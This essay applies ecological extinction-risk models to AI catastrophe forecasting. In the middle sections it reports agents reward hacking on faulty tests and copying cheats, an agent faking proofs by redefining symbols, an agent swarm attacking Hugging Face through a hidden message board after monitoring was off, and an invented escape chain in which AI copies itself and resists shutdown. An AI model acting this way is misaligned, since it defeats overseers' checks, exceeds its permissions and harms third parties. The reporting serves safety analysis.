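The simplified example assumed that each year's conditions are independent of the last, so the chance that the next five years are all bad is 1 in 32, or 3%. If each year instead has a 90% chance of being like the one before, half of all years are still bad, but the chance of five bad years in a row rises to 33%. Ecologists call noise that is correlated from year to year in this way "coloured".

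The effect of environmental fluctuations depends on how long conditions last compared with the time the population needs to recover. Ovaskainen and Meerson describe a model in which weak, rapid fluctuations preserve the exponential law but reduce b, while strong, rapid ones produce the power law, with most extinctions coming from short, severe episodes. If conditions change slowly enough, the population dies out during a long spell of fairly mild hardship, and the mean time to extinction hardly depends on the carrying capacity K.

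Spanio, Hidalgo and Muñoz (2017), in *Impact of environmental colored noise in single-species population dynamics*, study a model in which the death rate is 1 and the birth rate varies around its average with a variance of 0.1. A very large population needs an average birth rate of 1 to persist, with or without these fluctuations. But if departures from the average last about 5 units of time, the population can repeatedly fall close to extinction at average birth rates up to 1 + 5 × 0.1, or 1.5. If they last only 1 unit, the limit is 1.1.

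Sudden catastrophes also give a power law. Suppose each one leaves 13.5% of the population alive, and the population then grows by 5% a year. In Lande's model, growth outpaces the losses if catastrophes strike less than once every 40 years on average. Doubling K more than doubles the mean time to extinction only if they strike less than about once every 130 years. Lande found no general rule for whether catastrophes or ordinary environmental fluctuations are more dangerous, since catastrophes are an extreme form of those fluctuations.

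Under a strong Allee effect, a population tends to shrink once it falls below a critical size. According to Ovaskainen and Meerson, the mean time to extinction then depends mainly on how long chance takes to carry the population from K down to that size. A modeller can therefore treat the critical size as the absorbing threshold. A population of 500 with a critical size of 400 is only 100 animals from that threshold, so measuring its safety by the full 500 would greatly overestimate it.

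### Ordinary fluctuations are a poor guide to rare ones

The classic results rely on the diffusion approximation, the small-step method mentioned earlier, which replaces separate births and deaths with smooth random motion of the same mean and variance. It misjudges extinction from a healthy level because such an extinction takes a long series of unlikely events, and small errors in their probabilities multiply.

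Take a population of 20 with no carrying capacity, in which births are five times as common as deaths. The exact probability that it ever dies out is (1/5)^20, or about 1 in 95 trillion. The approximation uses a mean growth per animal of 5 − 1 = 4 and a variance of 5 + 1 = 6, which gives e^(−2 × 4 × 20 / 6), or about 1 in 380 billion. That is 250 times too high. With 40 animals it would be about 60,000 times too high. If births were only 10% more common than deaths, both methods would give 15% for the population of 20.

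*Extinction in a self-regulating population with demographic and environmental noise* (Drummond and Drummond, 2008) warns that many published models contain these exponentially large errors. The classic power law depends on the same approximation, and Ovaskainen and Meerson described strong environmental noise combined with high growth as an open problem. Drummond and Drummond also point out that field biologists take a similar risk when they judge the danger of extinction by the size of ordinary fluctuations. Doing so assumes that extinction will come from a somewhat stronger fluctuation of the same kind. Someone who infers the chance of an unrecoverable AI outcome from the number of minor incidents makes the same assumption.

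A modeller can also mistake one kind of noise for the other. Suppose biologists observe 100 animals and find that the growth rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (an invented figure). The standard deviation they should expect at other population sizes depends on which kind of noise caused the variation.

| Population | If the noise is demographic | If the noise is environmental |
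|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 10,000 | 2 points | 20 points |

Melbourne and Hastings (2008), in *New stochastic Ricker models show that extinction risk could be much higher*, studied this mistake using laboratory flour beetles. Their full model included random births and deaths, a varying environment, the random sex of offspring and differences between individuals. Using it, they attributed most of the variability to demographic sources, which they would have mistaken for environmental ones under the standard simpler models. They concluded that estimates of extinction risk in the wild could be too low by orders of magnitude.

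Environmental noise is the greater threat to large populations, but demographic noise gets worse as a population shrinks, as the top row shows. A modeller who mistakes demographic noise for environmental noise will therefore underestimate the danger at low numbers. The bottom row shows the opposite error, where a modeller mistakes shared noise for independent noise and thinks a large population is much safer than it is. The second error is more worrying for AI, because people often rely on having many systems or safeguards.

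### Six safeguards and a common cause

The comparison with AI is only an illustration, since the ecologists' formulas describe animals. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals have a failure on a typical day, and a day with 50 failures practically never happens. If instead all the systems run on the same model, and on 1% of days a flaw in its weights (the numbers it learned in training) disables every copy, the average is still ten failures a day. But all 1,000 hospitals lose their systems together about once every 100 days, and connecting more hospitals to the same model would not make this rarer.

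Safeguards can share causes of failure too. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

Real safeguards probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose there are six, each of which fails 10% of the time. If they are independent, all six fail together with a probability of 0.1^6, or one in a million. Now suppose that 1% of the time a common cause disables all of them. To keep each safeguard's overall failure rate at 10%, it must fail 9.1% of the time when the common cause is absent. The probability that all n safeguards fail is then:

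P = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091^n

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.00% |

With six safeguards, the common cause makes total failure about 10,000 times as likely, even though the correlation between any two safeguards is only 0.09, which might look negligible. After the third safeguard, adding more of the same kind reduces the risk very little. A different safeguard that fails 30% of the time but is unaffected by the common cause would cut the risk from 1% to 0.3%. Dung and Mai similarly say that research funding should often favour techniques that fail in unusual ways over more reliable ones that fail along with the rest.

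"AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective" compares seven alignment techniques against seven general ways of failing and tentatively concludes that the techniques share many of them. One is an unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", the lost performance or extra expense of making a system safe. A company that is losing customers to a rival may weaken its testing, monitoring and training safeguards all at once. Competitive pressure can also last for years, so it resembles slowly changing environmental noise more than a brief shock.

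### How often do AI systems fail together?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, even though different companies built them. The paper suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible reasons.

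These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared defect than they look. Suppose three perfect forecasters each give a 50% chance of heads before every toss of a fair coin. Their errors are always identical, so the correlation is 1, but nothing is wrong with any of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we should expect. That depends on how hard the questions are, which researchers often have to infer from the models' own mistakes.

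*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) partly meets this objection by subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. More capable models still made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer, and links similarity to a shared developer, architecture and size. So a company that uses one model to check another should not multiply their error rates as if the errors were independent, especially if both models come from the same developer.

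### Cheating that spreads

Failures can also start separately and become shared when one system copies another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that just returned the expected answer, and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

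Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 (34%) of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent assigned to cheat and 64 assigned to be honest. The other agents could see six neighbours' previous code, but not whether the system had accepted it. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An evaluator who had tested only lone agents would have had little basis for predicting how the group would behave.

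A cause common to all the agents had a large effect even when cheating could not spread from one agent to another by copying. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and no such message.

Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents in the study were copies of a single OpenAI model, so some of the similarity in their behaviour may come from shared weights. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

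The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case at Google DeepMind in which an agent working on mathematical proofs found a cheat that nobody had planted. By redefining a theorem's symbols, the agent could make an unproven conjecture trivially true. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick and copied it. The swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Most of the agents never cheated, but the results were still compromised because all the agents' work went into the same library.

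In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) distinguishes failures that spread between agents from failures that spread through a shared environment, such as a code repository that thousands of agents read. A single harmful feature in that environment could cause many agents to fail at once. Anderson recommends that companies monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

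### Where the analogy with noise fails

Unlike a drought striking a population, an AI system may look for the weakest part of its safeguards. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. They divided up the work and assigned risky experiments to agents with little left to gain. Many recognised that they were breaking the rules but continued.

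Such behaviour can raise the failure rate even if the safeguards stay the same. Suppose there are 1,000 possible ways to attack the six safeguards, and 10 of them get past all six because of a shared flaw. If the system picked one at random each time, 1% of its attacks would succeed. A system that can keep trying has a better than even chance of finding one of the ten within 70 attempts, and it can then use the same method every time. Its long-run success rate would rise from 1% to nearly 100%. The blocked attempts would give defenders many chances to respond, but only if someone was monitoring them. Anderson notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI later cleared the agents' hidden message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set up another.

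People can exploit safeguards in a similar way. Anderson describes a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Multiplying the agents' failure rates would miss this danger, because each agent could do its task without seeing anything wrong.

Anderson doubts that the Hugging Face attack was carried out by "schemers", systems that hide a lasting goal and wait for a chance to act on it. The agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, and seeing others attack encouraged them to continue. Anderson considers this kind of shared failure less dangerous than coordinated scheming. But it could still invalidate a safety argument that relies on current models having no lasting goals of their own.

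Unlike ecological noise, agents can also respond in ways that reduce the risk. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 after a second warning. In that experiment, the system had not yet labelled the cheat as accepted. In another, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the system had labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. A model of AI failures may therefore need to include how quickly warnings arrive as well as how often systems fail.

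## Judge how much data the estimate needs

When analysts estimate the drift from a limited record, a small error can reverse the conclusion. In the central random-walk example, σ was 0.3, the threshold was one hundredth of the starting size and the drift was −0.025 a year, which gave a 36% risk of crossing the threshold within 100 years. With a drift of +0.025 a year, the risk would be 3%.

Ten years of counts cannot distinguish these two populations. The standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimated drift, equals σ divided by the square root of the record's length in years. For ten years, that is 0.3/√10, or about 0.095, nearly twice the difference between the two drifts. A 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time, extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so an estimated drift of zero has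 an interval from −0.19 to +0.19. The population is almost certain to cross the threshold within the century if its drift is −0.19, but has only about a 5 in a billion chance of doing so if its drift is +0.19. Narrowing the interval to ±0.025 would take about 550 years of counts.

Counting more often over the same period would not help, because the extra counts don't affect the estimated drift. Weekly counts would give a much better estimate of the noise, but after ten years the standard error of the drift would still be 0.095.

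### The case against the numbers

Ecologists have argued about this problem since the 1990s. *Uncertainty and the Assessment of Extinction Probabilities* (Ludwig 1996) objected that simple simulations used a single set of parameter values, and argued that a proper assessment had to consider uncertainty about those values. In 1999 Ludwig asked whether it was meaningful to estimate a probability of extinction at all. According to Hakoyama, Ludwig found that models fitted to short records gave very wide confidence intervals, and warned that ignoring these intervals could make assessments too optimistic.

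A year later, Fieberg and Ellner worked out the narrowest interval that anyone could hope for. Ellner and Holmes (2008), in *Commentary on Holmes et al. (2007)*, give the formula:

Φ(Φ^(−1)(P) ± 1.96 × √(T/n))

Here P is the estimated risk, T is the forecast horizon and n is the length of the record in years. Φ^(−1) converts P into a position on the bell curve. The formula moves that position up and down by the possible error, and Φ converts the results back into probabilities. The formula assumes that the counts contain no errors, that the analyst knows the noise level, and that few runs cross the threshold and climb back above it.

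Even under these generous assumptions, if the forecast covers a period as long as the record, an estimated risk of 50% has an interval from 2.5% to 97.5%. If it covers a tenth of that period, the interval is 27% to 73%. Fieberg and Ellner concluded that forecasts were typically reliable only for horizons of 10–20% of the monitoring period. A forecast for the next century would therefore need 500 to 1,000 years of data.

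### Tests on real populations

The most encouraging evidence came from Brook, O'Grady and colleagues (2000), in *Predictive accuracy of population viability analysis in conservation biology*. They took records of 21 wild populations, mostly birds and mammals, and used the first half of each to build models in five software packages. For each population, they calculated the size it had a given chance, such as 50%, of falling below. They then checked how many populations actually fell below that size in the second half of the records.

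| Predicted chance of falling below the threshold | Populations expected to do so | Populations that did, depending on the software |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 19 | 16 to 19 |
| 50% | about 10 | 8 to 11 |
| 10% | about 2 | 1 to 4 |

The predictions showed no significant bias, and Brook and colleagues concluded that PVA was accurate enough for managing endangered species. But only one of the 21 populations went extinct, so the study mainly tested forecasts of decline. The sample was also too small to establish much about rare events. In the bottom row, counts of one and four declines both passed the statistical test, although they are half and almost double the expected number.

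Ellner and colleagues replied in 2002 that being right on average does not make individual forecasts precise. Suppose ten populations are certain to decline and ten are perfectly safe. An analyst who gives all 20 a 50% chance of decline will predict the number of declines exactly, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide which populations to protect. Brook and colleagues answered that PVA was still the most transparent quantitative method available. Transparency is a good reason to prefer PVA to an unexplained guess, but it does not narrow the intervals.

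Coulson, Mace and colleagues raised a different objection, that the selection of studies had biased the test. They argued that PVA can predict extinction accurately only if the data are extensive and reliable and the distribution of birth and death rates stays the same or changes predictably. They added that catastrophes have probably caused many extinctions, but that estimates of how often catastrophes happen are unreliable. Brook and colleagues had warned that their results might not hold if birth and death rates changed substantially.

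### When the intervals are narrower

Holmes and colleagues used simulations to test individual forecasts more directly. Ten years of data were not enough, since the estimated risks ranged from 0 to 1. With 20 years, they could make fairly precise forecasts up to 50 years ahead for some populations, especially declining ones. Forecasts were much worse for a population that slowly wandered around a stable level, because its true drift was zero and small errors in either direction produced opposite long-term predictions.

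Another test of the method used 20 years of data from about 60 real populations to forecast the next ten years. The average estimated risk was about right, and populations with low estimated risks tended to suffer fewer severe declines. This partly answers Ellner's objection, although the method underestimated low and moderate risks.

Ellner and Holmes then wrote a joint paper, in which they found that the original criticism still applied to estimated risks between 25% and 75%, whose intervals covered most of the range from 0 to 1. But the populations that Holmes and colleagues had studied were unusually steady, with a median σ of 0.08, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 in studies that had found extreme uncertainty. For steady populations, fewer combinations of threshold and horizon give risks in that middle range.

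For example, suppose an analyst has 25 yearly counts of a population with an estimated drift of −0.1 and wants to know the risk that it will fall to one hundredth of its size within 20 years. If σ is 0.08, even the upper end of the interval is well below one in a million. If σ is 0.25, the estimated risk is 1.4%, but the interval extends to about 34%.

Comparing options can require less precision than estimating a risk. *Reliability of Relative Predictions in Population Viability Analysis* (McCarthy, Andelman and Possingham, 2003) simulated 160 imaginary species. With ten years of data, the predicted 100-year risks were almost useless for a quarter of the species, varying across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 depending on the simulated record. But with the same amount of data, the predictions identified the better of two conservation measures 67% of the time, a modest improvement on the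 50% expected by chance. With 100 years of data, they did so 92% of the time.

### Why extreme risks need less data

Hakoyama's *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* reopened the question in 2025, and the journal *Methods in Ecology and Evolution* published Hakoyama's paper in 2026. It combines the drift, the noise, the distance to the threshold and the horizon into two numbers:

w = (x + μt) / (σ√t)

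z = (x − μt) / (σ√t)

Here w is how far above the threshold a typical run would end, in units of the spread between runs, and it is negative if that run would end below the threshold. The same measure with the drift reversed is z. In the central example, w is 0.70 and z is 2.37. The risk of crossing depends only on w and z, and is approximately Φ(−w) when z is large.

Statisticians know how estimates of w and z vary from one data set to another, so Hakoyama can calculate an interval for each and combine the two into an interval for the risk. In simulations covering 2,688 combinations of parameters, the 95% intervals for the risk missed the true value 5.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

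Extreme risks are easier to estimate than moderate ones. With a 20-year record and a 100-year horizon, the interval for w extends about 4.4 units either way, even if the analyst knows how large the noise is. If the estimate of w is 0, the true value could be anywhere from −4.4 to 4.4, and the risk could be anything from almost zero to almost 100%. If the estimate is 8, w is probably at least 3.6, so the risk is probably no more than about 0.02%. The error in w is the same, but it hardly affects the risk so far from the threshold. If the estimate is −8, crossing is almost certain by the same reasoning.

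Hakoyama (2026) says in a plain-language account, *Can extinction risk be reliably estimated even with limited data?*, that a record only 10–20% as long as the horizon can be enough when the true risk is low or high enough. Fieberg and Ellner had said almost the reverse, that the horizon should be only 10–20% as long as the record. Their formula shows how both can be right. The next table uses it to calculate how many years of data an analyst would need to show that a 100-year risk is below 10%.

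| Estimated risk within 100 years | Length of record needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 2,900 years |
| 1% | about 350 years |
| 0.1% | about 120 years |
| 1 in a million | about 32 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 17 years |

Estimating the noise as well would require longer records, while a population with strong upward drift could need less data. "Sufficiently low" can mean far lower than most readers would guess. Hakoyama argues that middling risks occupy only a small part of the possible range of w and z, so most real cases should be easier. But people often commission a forecast because they don't know whether a population is safe, and those populations may be more likely to fall in the difficult part of the range.

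### The Japanese eel

Hakoyama applied the method to two records of Japanese eel harvests from 1957 to 2020, one of young glass eels and one of older eels. Both harvests fell by more than 95%, and the Red List classes the species as Endangered because of its decline. Yet the estimated probability of extinction within 100 years was about 4 in 100 million from the older eels, with an interval reaching 0.4%, and about 3 in 10^22 from the glass eels.

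These risks are low partly because the threshold is so far below the latest harvest of older eels, which was about 300,000 times as large. At the estimated drift of −0.059 a year, a typical run would lose 99.7% of its eels over the century and still end at about 800 times the threshold. If the threshold were one hundredth of the latest harvest, the risk would be nearly 90% with the same drift and noise. The forecast is good evidence that past trends and fluctuations would not eliminate the species within a century, but it does not show that the eels are doing well.

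The figure of 3 in 10^22 is not a realistic chance of extinction, because the model leaves out new diseases and failures of the spawning grounds, either of which is surely more likely than that. A confidence interval accounts for errors in the drift and the noise but not for the chance that the model is wrong, which can matter far more when the calculated risk is tiny.

### Short AI records and changing trends

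The invented company described earlier had reviewers who could handle ten times as many AI actions as they received. With no trend and a σ of 0.5, it had about a 15% chance of running short of reviewers within ten years. If the company had estimated that flat trend from seven years of measurements, roughly the length of the current era of AI, the standard error of the drift would be 0.19, and the interval around the 15% would run from 0.1% to 88%. Daily measurements would not narrow the interval much, because the record would still cover only seven years.

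Hakoyama also treats the distance to the threshold as known. For AI, that distance is often the least certain part of the estimate. If reviewers lost control when their capacity was still three times demand, perhaps because difficult cases need much more time, the risk would be 45% instead of 15%.

A longer record would help only if the process stayed the same. The basic method assumes constant drift and noise, and independent, normally distributed yearly changes. Hakoyama found that it still worked fairly well with moderate counting errors, correlated fluctuations and weak density dependence, especially after a correction to the noise estimate. But Hakoyama says that structural breaks, heavy-tailed noise, strong dependence on the current state, rare catastrophes and serious reporting problems would need separate checks.

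An AI series could have all of these problems. A new training method or law can cause a structural break, an abrupt change in the trend. Companies may respond to a shrinking safety margin, which would make the drift depend on the margin. A single flaw in a widely used model can cause a much larger loss than ordinary fluctuations would suggest. The measurements can change when developers replace a test that their systems have mastered, or when an incident database receives more reports.

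Suppose the log of the company's ratio of review capacity to demand rose by 0.1 a year for six years. The company then gave its AI systems more tools, and in the seventh year the log ratio fell by 0.2. An analyst who averages over all seven years gets a drift of about +0.06 a year and a ten-year risk of about 8%. If the new trend continues, the risk is 55%. Using only the last year would avoid mixing the two periods, but the standard error of the drift would be 0.5, too large to tell whether the ratio was rising or falling.

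Ecologists have disagreed about whether gradual changes in the parameters make extinction risk harder to estimate. According to Hakoyama, Halley suggested in 2003 that such changes could make the risk less sensitive to the growth rate and so easier to estimate. Ellner replied that they also make the parameters harder to estimate, especially from limited data. Ellner's point seems more relevant to AI, where records are short and changes may be abrupt.

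Fieberg and Ellner's rule suggests that seven years of AI data can be used to forecast only the next 8 to 17 months. Researchers could also copy Brook and colleagues' test by using early data from many companies to predict which would run short of reviewers, then checking those predictions against later data. This would test forecasts of a recoverable shortage, but a forecast of permanent loss would still need other evidence or expert judgement.

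### Warning signs in a published estimate

A reader who has only the final probability can still ask how the forecaster obtained it. Any of these signs is a reason to trust it less:

- There is no interval around the probability. If the forecaster gives the drift and its standard error, recalculate the risk at both ends of the drift's interval.
- The interval treats the noise as known. In Hakoyama's simulations, supposedly 95% intervals of this kind missed the true risk 27% of the time on average.
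- The risk is middling, say between 5% and 95%, and the horizon is longer than the record.
- The record contains thousands of observations but covers only a few years.
- The noise comes from a short, calm period. *Reliability of absolute and relative predictions of population persistence* found that short records gave biased and unreliable estimates of variance, especially when growth rates were strongly correlated over time, and that reliable predictions took several decades of data.
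- The system falls outside the conditions in which the model works. COSEWIC, the committee that assesses endangered wildlife in Canada, warns that the random walk performs poorly for small, highly variable populations and when density dependence is extreme.
- The forecaster tested the model on the data used to fit it, or checked only whether it was right on average.
- The trend combines data from before and after a major change in the technology, the rules or the way people collected the data.
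- The probability is extremely small, and the forecaster has not estimated the chance of a disaster that the model leaves out.

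## Supply numbers when no such catastrophe has been observed

Nobody has yet observed an unrecoverable outcome caused by AI, so forecasters have to estimate its hazard rate from indirect evidence, without even the short records of population changes that some ecologists work from. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a review of 67 published claims about existential hazards, found that every method had drawbacks and none was best for all purposes.

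### What four quiet years exclude

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the four years since then have passed without an AI catastrophe. If the yearly probability of catastrophe were a constant p, the chance of four clear years would be (1 − p)^4. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that the record fails to exclude at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

Four years without a catastrophe exclude, at 95% confidence, only constant yearly probabilities above about 53%. A probability of 40% a year is not excluded, although it would leave less than a 1% chance of getting through another decade. The limit for a record of n years is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n for longer records because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

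| Years without catastrophe | Highest constant yearly probability not excluded |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Aviation regulators can set much stricter limits because they have many aircraft to observe, while a single civilisation adds only one year of evidence per year. The US standard allows a catastrophic failure less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 aircraft in constant use with no such failure could demonstrate this in about 34 years.

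The calculation also assumes that the danger has been constant. If the hazard is concentrated at the end of a period, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*, we can learn little about it from the absence of a catastrophe early in that period.

### When the rate itself is uncertain

Besides excluding the highest rates, a forecaster who can say how likely each plausible rate is can average over them. As an invented example, suppose the forecaster thinks the yearly hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. The world's chance of surviving a century is 90.5% at the lower rate and 0.6% at the higher one. The average is 45.5%, so the probability of catastrophe within the century is about 54%.

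The forecaster puts half their probability on a world that will almost certainly be lost and half on one that will probably survive. Averaging the two worlds' rates before compounding gives 2.55% a year, or a 92% probability of catastrophe over a century. This is far too high because it treats every world as moderately dangerous, when much of the risk is concentrated in a world that can be lost only once.

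A forecaster who starts out considering annual catastrophe rates of 5% and 0.1% equally likely should also give more weight to the lower rate after each year without a catastrophe, because survival is less likely at the higher rate. After n such years, the probability of the 5% rate is 0.95^n / (0.95^n + 0.999^n).

| Clear years so far | Probability that the rate is 5% | Hazard for the next year |
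|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 45% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 38% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The forecast hazard falls even though the world isn't getting safer. It stops falling near 0.1% only because the forecaster never considered a lower rate. A comment on an online forum, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, gives an example of how strange such a floor can become. If a civilisation had survived for 2 million years, a fixed annual risk of 1 in 10,000 would still imply practically no chance of it lasting another million, and most people would conclude that the rate was wrong.

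Four years without a catastrophe are too few to settle a disagreement about the rate. Someone who began 90% sure of the high rate would still be 88% sure, and someone who began 10% sure would be 8% sure. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* uses this kind of Bayesian reasoning to argue that an unprecedented catastrophe has no standard probability, because two people can handle the evidence correctly and still disagree if they started from different assumptions.

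### A record that only survivors can read

Historical records also can't include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes disasters such as asteroid impacts look rarer than they are.

Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of striking each of 1,000 worlds in a century, and kills everyone in 90% of the worlds it strikes. After a century, 500 worlds have had no disaster, 450 are dead, and 50 have had the disaster and survived. Only about 9% of the 550 surviving worlds have a disaster on record, although the true rate is 50%. If the disaster always killed everyone, survivors would always find a clean record, however high the true rate was.

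Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that this selection effect biases estimates of risk. A calculation shows why one might agree. If we add another 1,000 worlds in which the disaster has only a 10% chance of striking, 900 of them have a quiet century, compared with 500 of the first 1,000. A historian who knows only that the past century was quiet could be in any of these 1,400 worlds, and 900 of them, or 64%, have the lower rate. A calculation that ignored selection would give the same answer, since a quiet century is 1.8 times as likely at the lower rate. The deaths make disasters rarer in the records, but they also leave fewer survivors in the dangerous worlds, and the two effects cancel.

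The dispute is therefore about whether historians may count their own survival as evidence. If they take their survival for granted and start with even odds between the two rates, a century without a catastrophe raises the probability of the lower rate to only 52%.

The case for counting survival as evidence in the AI record seems strong, because people alive in 2022 could have predicted what they would observe in 2026. In the two-rate example, a forecaster can calculate today that 62% of the probability of surviving the next ten years comes from the low rate. A survivor who still gave the two rates even odds ten years from now would contradict that forecast without having learned anything to justify doing so. If survival counts, the 53% limit holds, though it is weak, whereas on the opposing view four years without extinction rule out nothing.

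The problem affects extinction most, because people who had permanently lost control of AI could still read the record, though they might not recognise what had happened. But even if Thomas is right, survivors' records cannot show how deadly a disaster is, because someone survived every case in them.

### Natural extinction and other reference classes

Humanity's long survival limits how high the risk of extinction from natural causes is likely to be. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, note that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. If it were 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% a century, the chance would be about 10%. They conclude that the true risk is almost certainly below the first rate and probably below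 the second. They also tested for survivorship bias and found it unlikely to undermine the result.

A modeller can use this bound for asteroids and supervolcanoes in a model with competing risks. It does not apply to AI, because advanced AI did not exist during those 200,000 years.

Another approach is to assume that things will last about as long again as they already have, a rule that *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* used for AI trends. In one common version, something that has lasted T years has a probability of t/(T + t) of ending within the next t years. If we apply the rule to civilisation's survival, the answer depends almost entirely on when we start counting. *The Era of Global Risk* warns that the rule cannot tell us when a particular society will collapse.

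| Start of the record | Length so far | Chance of ending within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Current era of AI (2019) | 7 years | 59% |
| Nuclear age (1945) | 81 years | 11% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 0.005% |

The rule gives no reason to choose one row over another. Forecasters have also tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

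### From small incidents to large ones

Narayanan and Kapoor say asteroids are an exception because scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones happen. Applying the same method to AI would mean counting small incidents and extending the trend.

Suppose that AI causes ten fatal incidents a year and that incidents become ten times rarer for every tenfold increase in deaths (both figures are invented). An incident that killed all 8 billion people would then have a yearly probability of about 1 in 800 million. If incidents became only about three times rarer at each step, the probability would be about 1 in 9,000. A few years of small incidents would be a poor basis for choosing between these rates of decline, and the rate might change for larger incidents.

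titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that there have been enough AI deaths to establish a trend, and expects that any trend would imply a tiny risk of extinction. It would also describe current AI, whereas people are worried about future systems. This is a different problem from the one with asteroids, since a large asteroid is much like a small one but an AI system able to overpower humanity would differ greatly from one that gives bad medical advice.

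### Building a probability from parts

To estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened, engineers often break it into steps. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the nuclear industry developed fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Event trees work forwards from an initial fault through the success or failure of each safety system.

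Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt these tools to AI at the organisation SaferAI. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into parts that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, which for now are mostly benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each part would change as AI systems reached higher scores.
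6. Combine the estimates by simulation, so that the result is a range.

In step 5, an expert might be told the hardest coding task a model can do, and estimate the chance that a criminal group could use the model to write a particular kind of malware. The experts do this for about five levels of ability, discuss their answers and then revise them. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks because reports of real AI incidents are too scarce for statistics and may be a poor guide to newer models. To check the review process, they gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, including three they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, though the check involved only one person, in a field with plenty of past attacks to learn from.

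Forecasters can estimate the hazard rate of an unrecoverable outcome by multiplying how often a dangerous sequence begins by the chance that it runs to completion. In an invented example, AI systems escape their developers' control five times a year. One escape in five goes unnoticed long enough for the system to copy itself, one in ten of those systems gains enough resources to resist shutdown, and 1% of those cases end in permanent loss. The hazard is 5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1% a year. Researchers could measure the early steps in tests, but they would still have to judge the probability of the last step, and changing it from 1% to 10% raises the hazard to 1% a year.

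Murray and colleagues acknowledge several other limits:

- The calculation includes no allowance for routes to harm that the analysts didn't think of.
- It probably understates risks in which a few extreme events do most of the damage. They recommend modelling those separately.
- The scenarios need so much detail that the method does not yet produce a figure for total risk.
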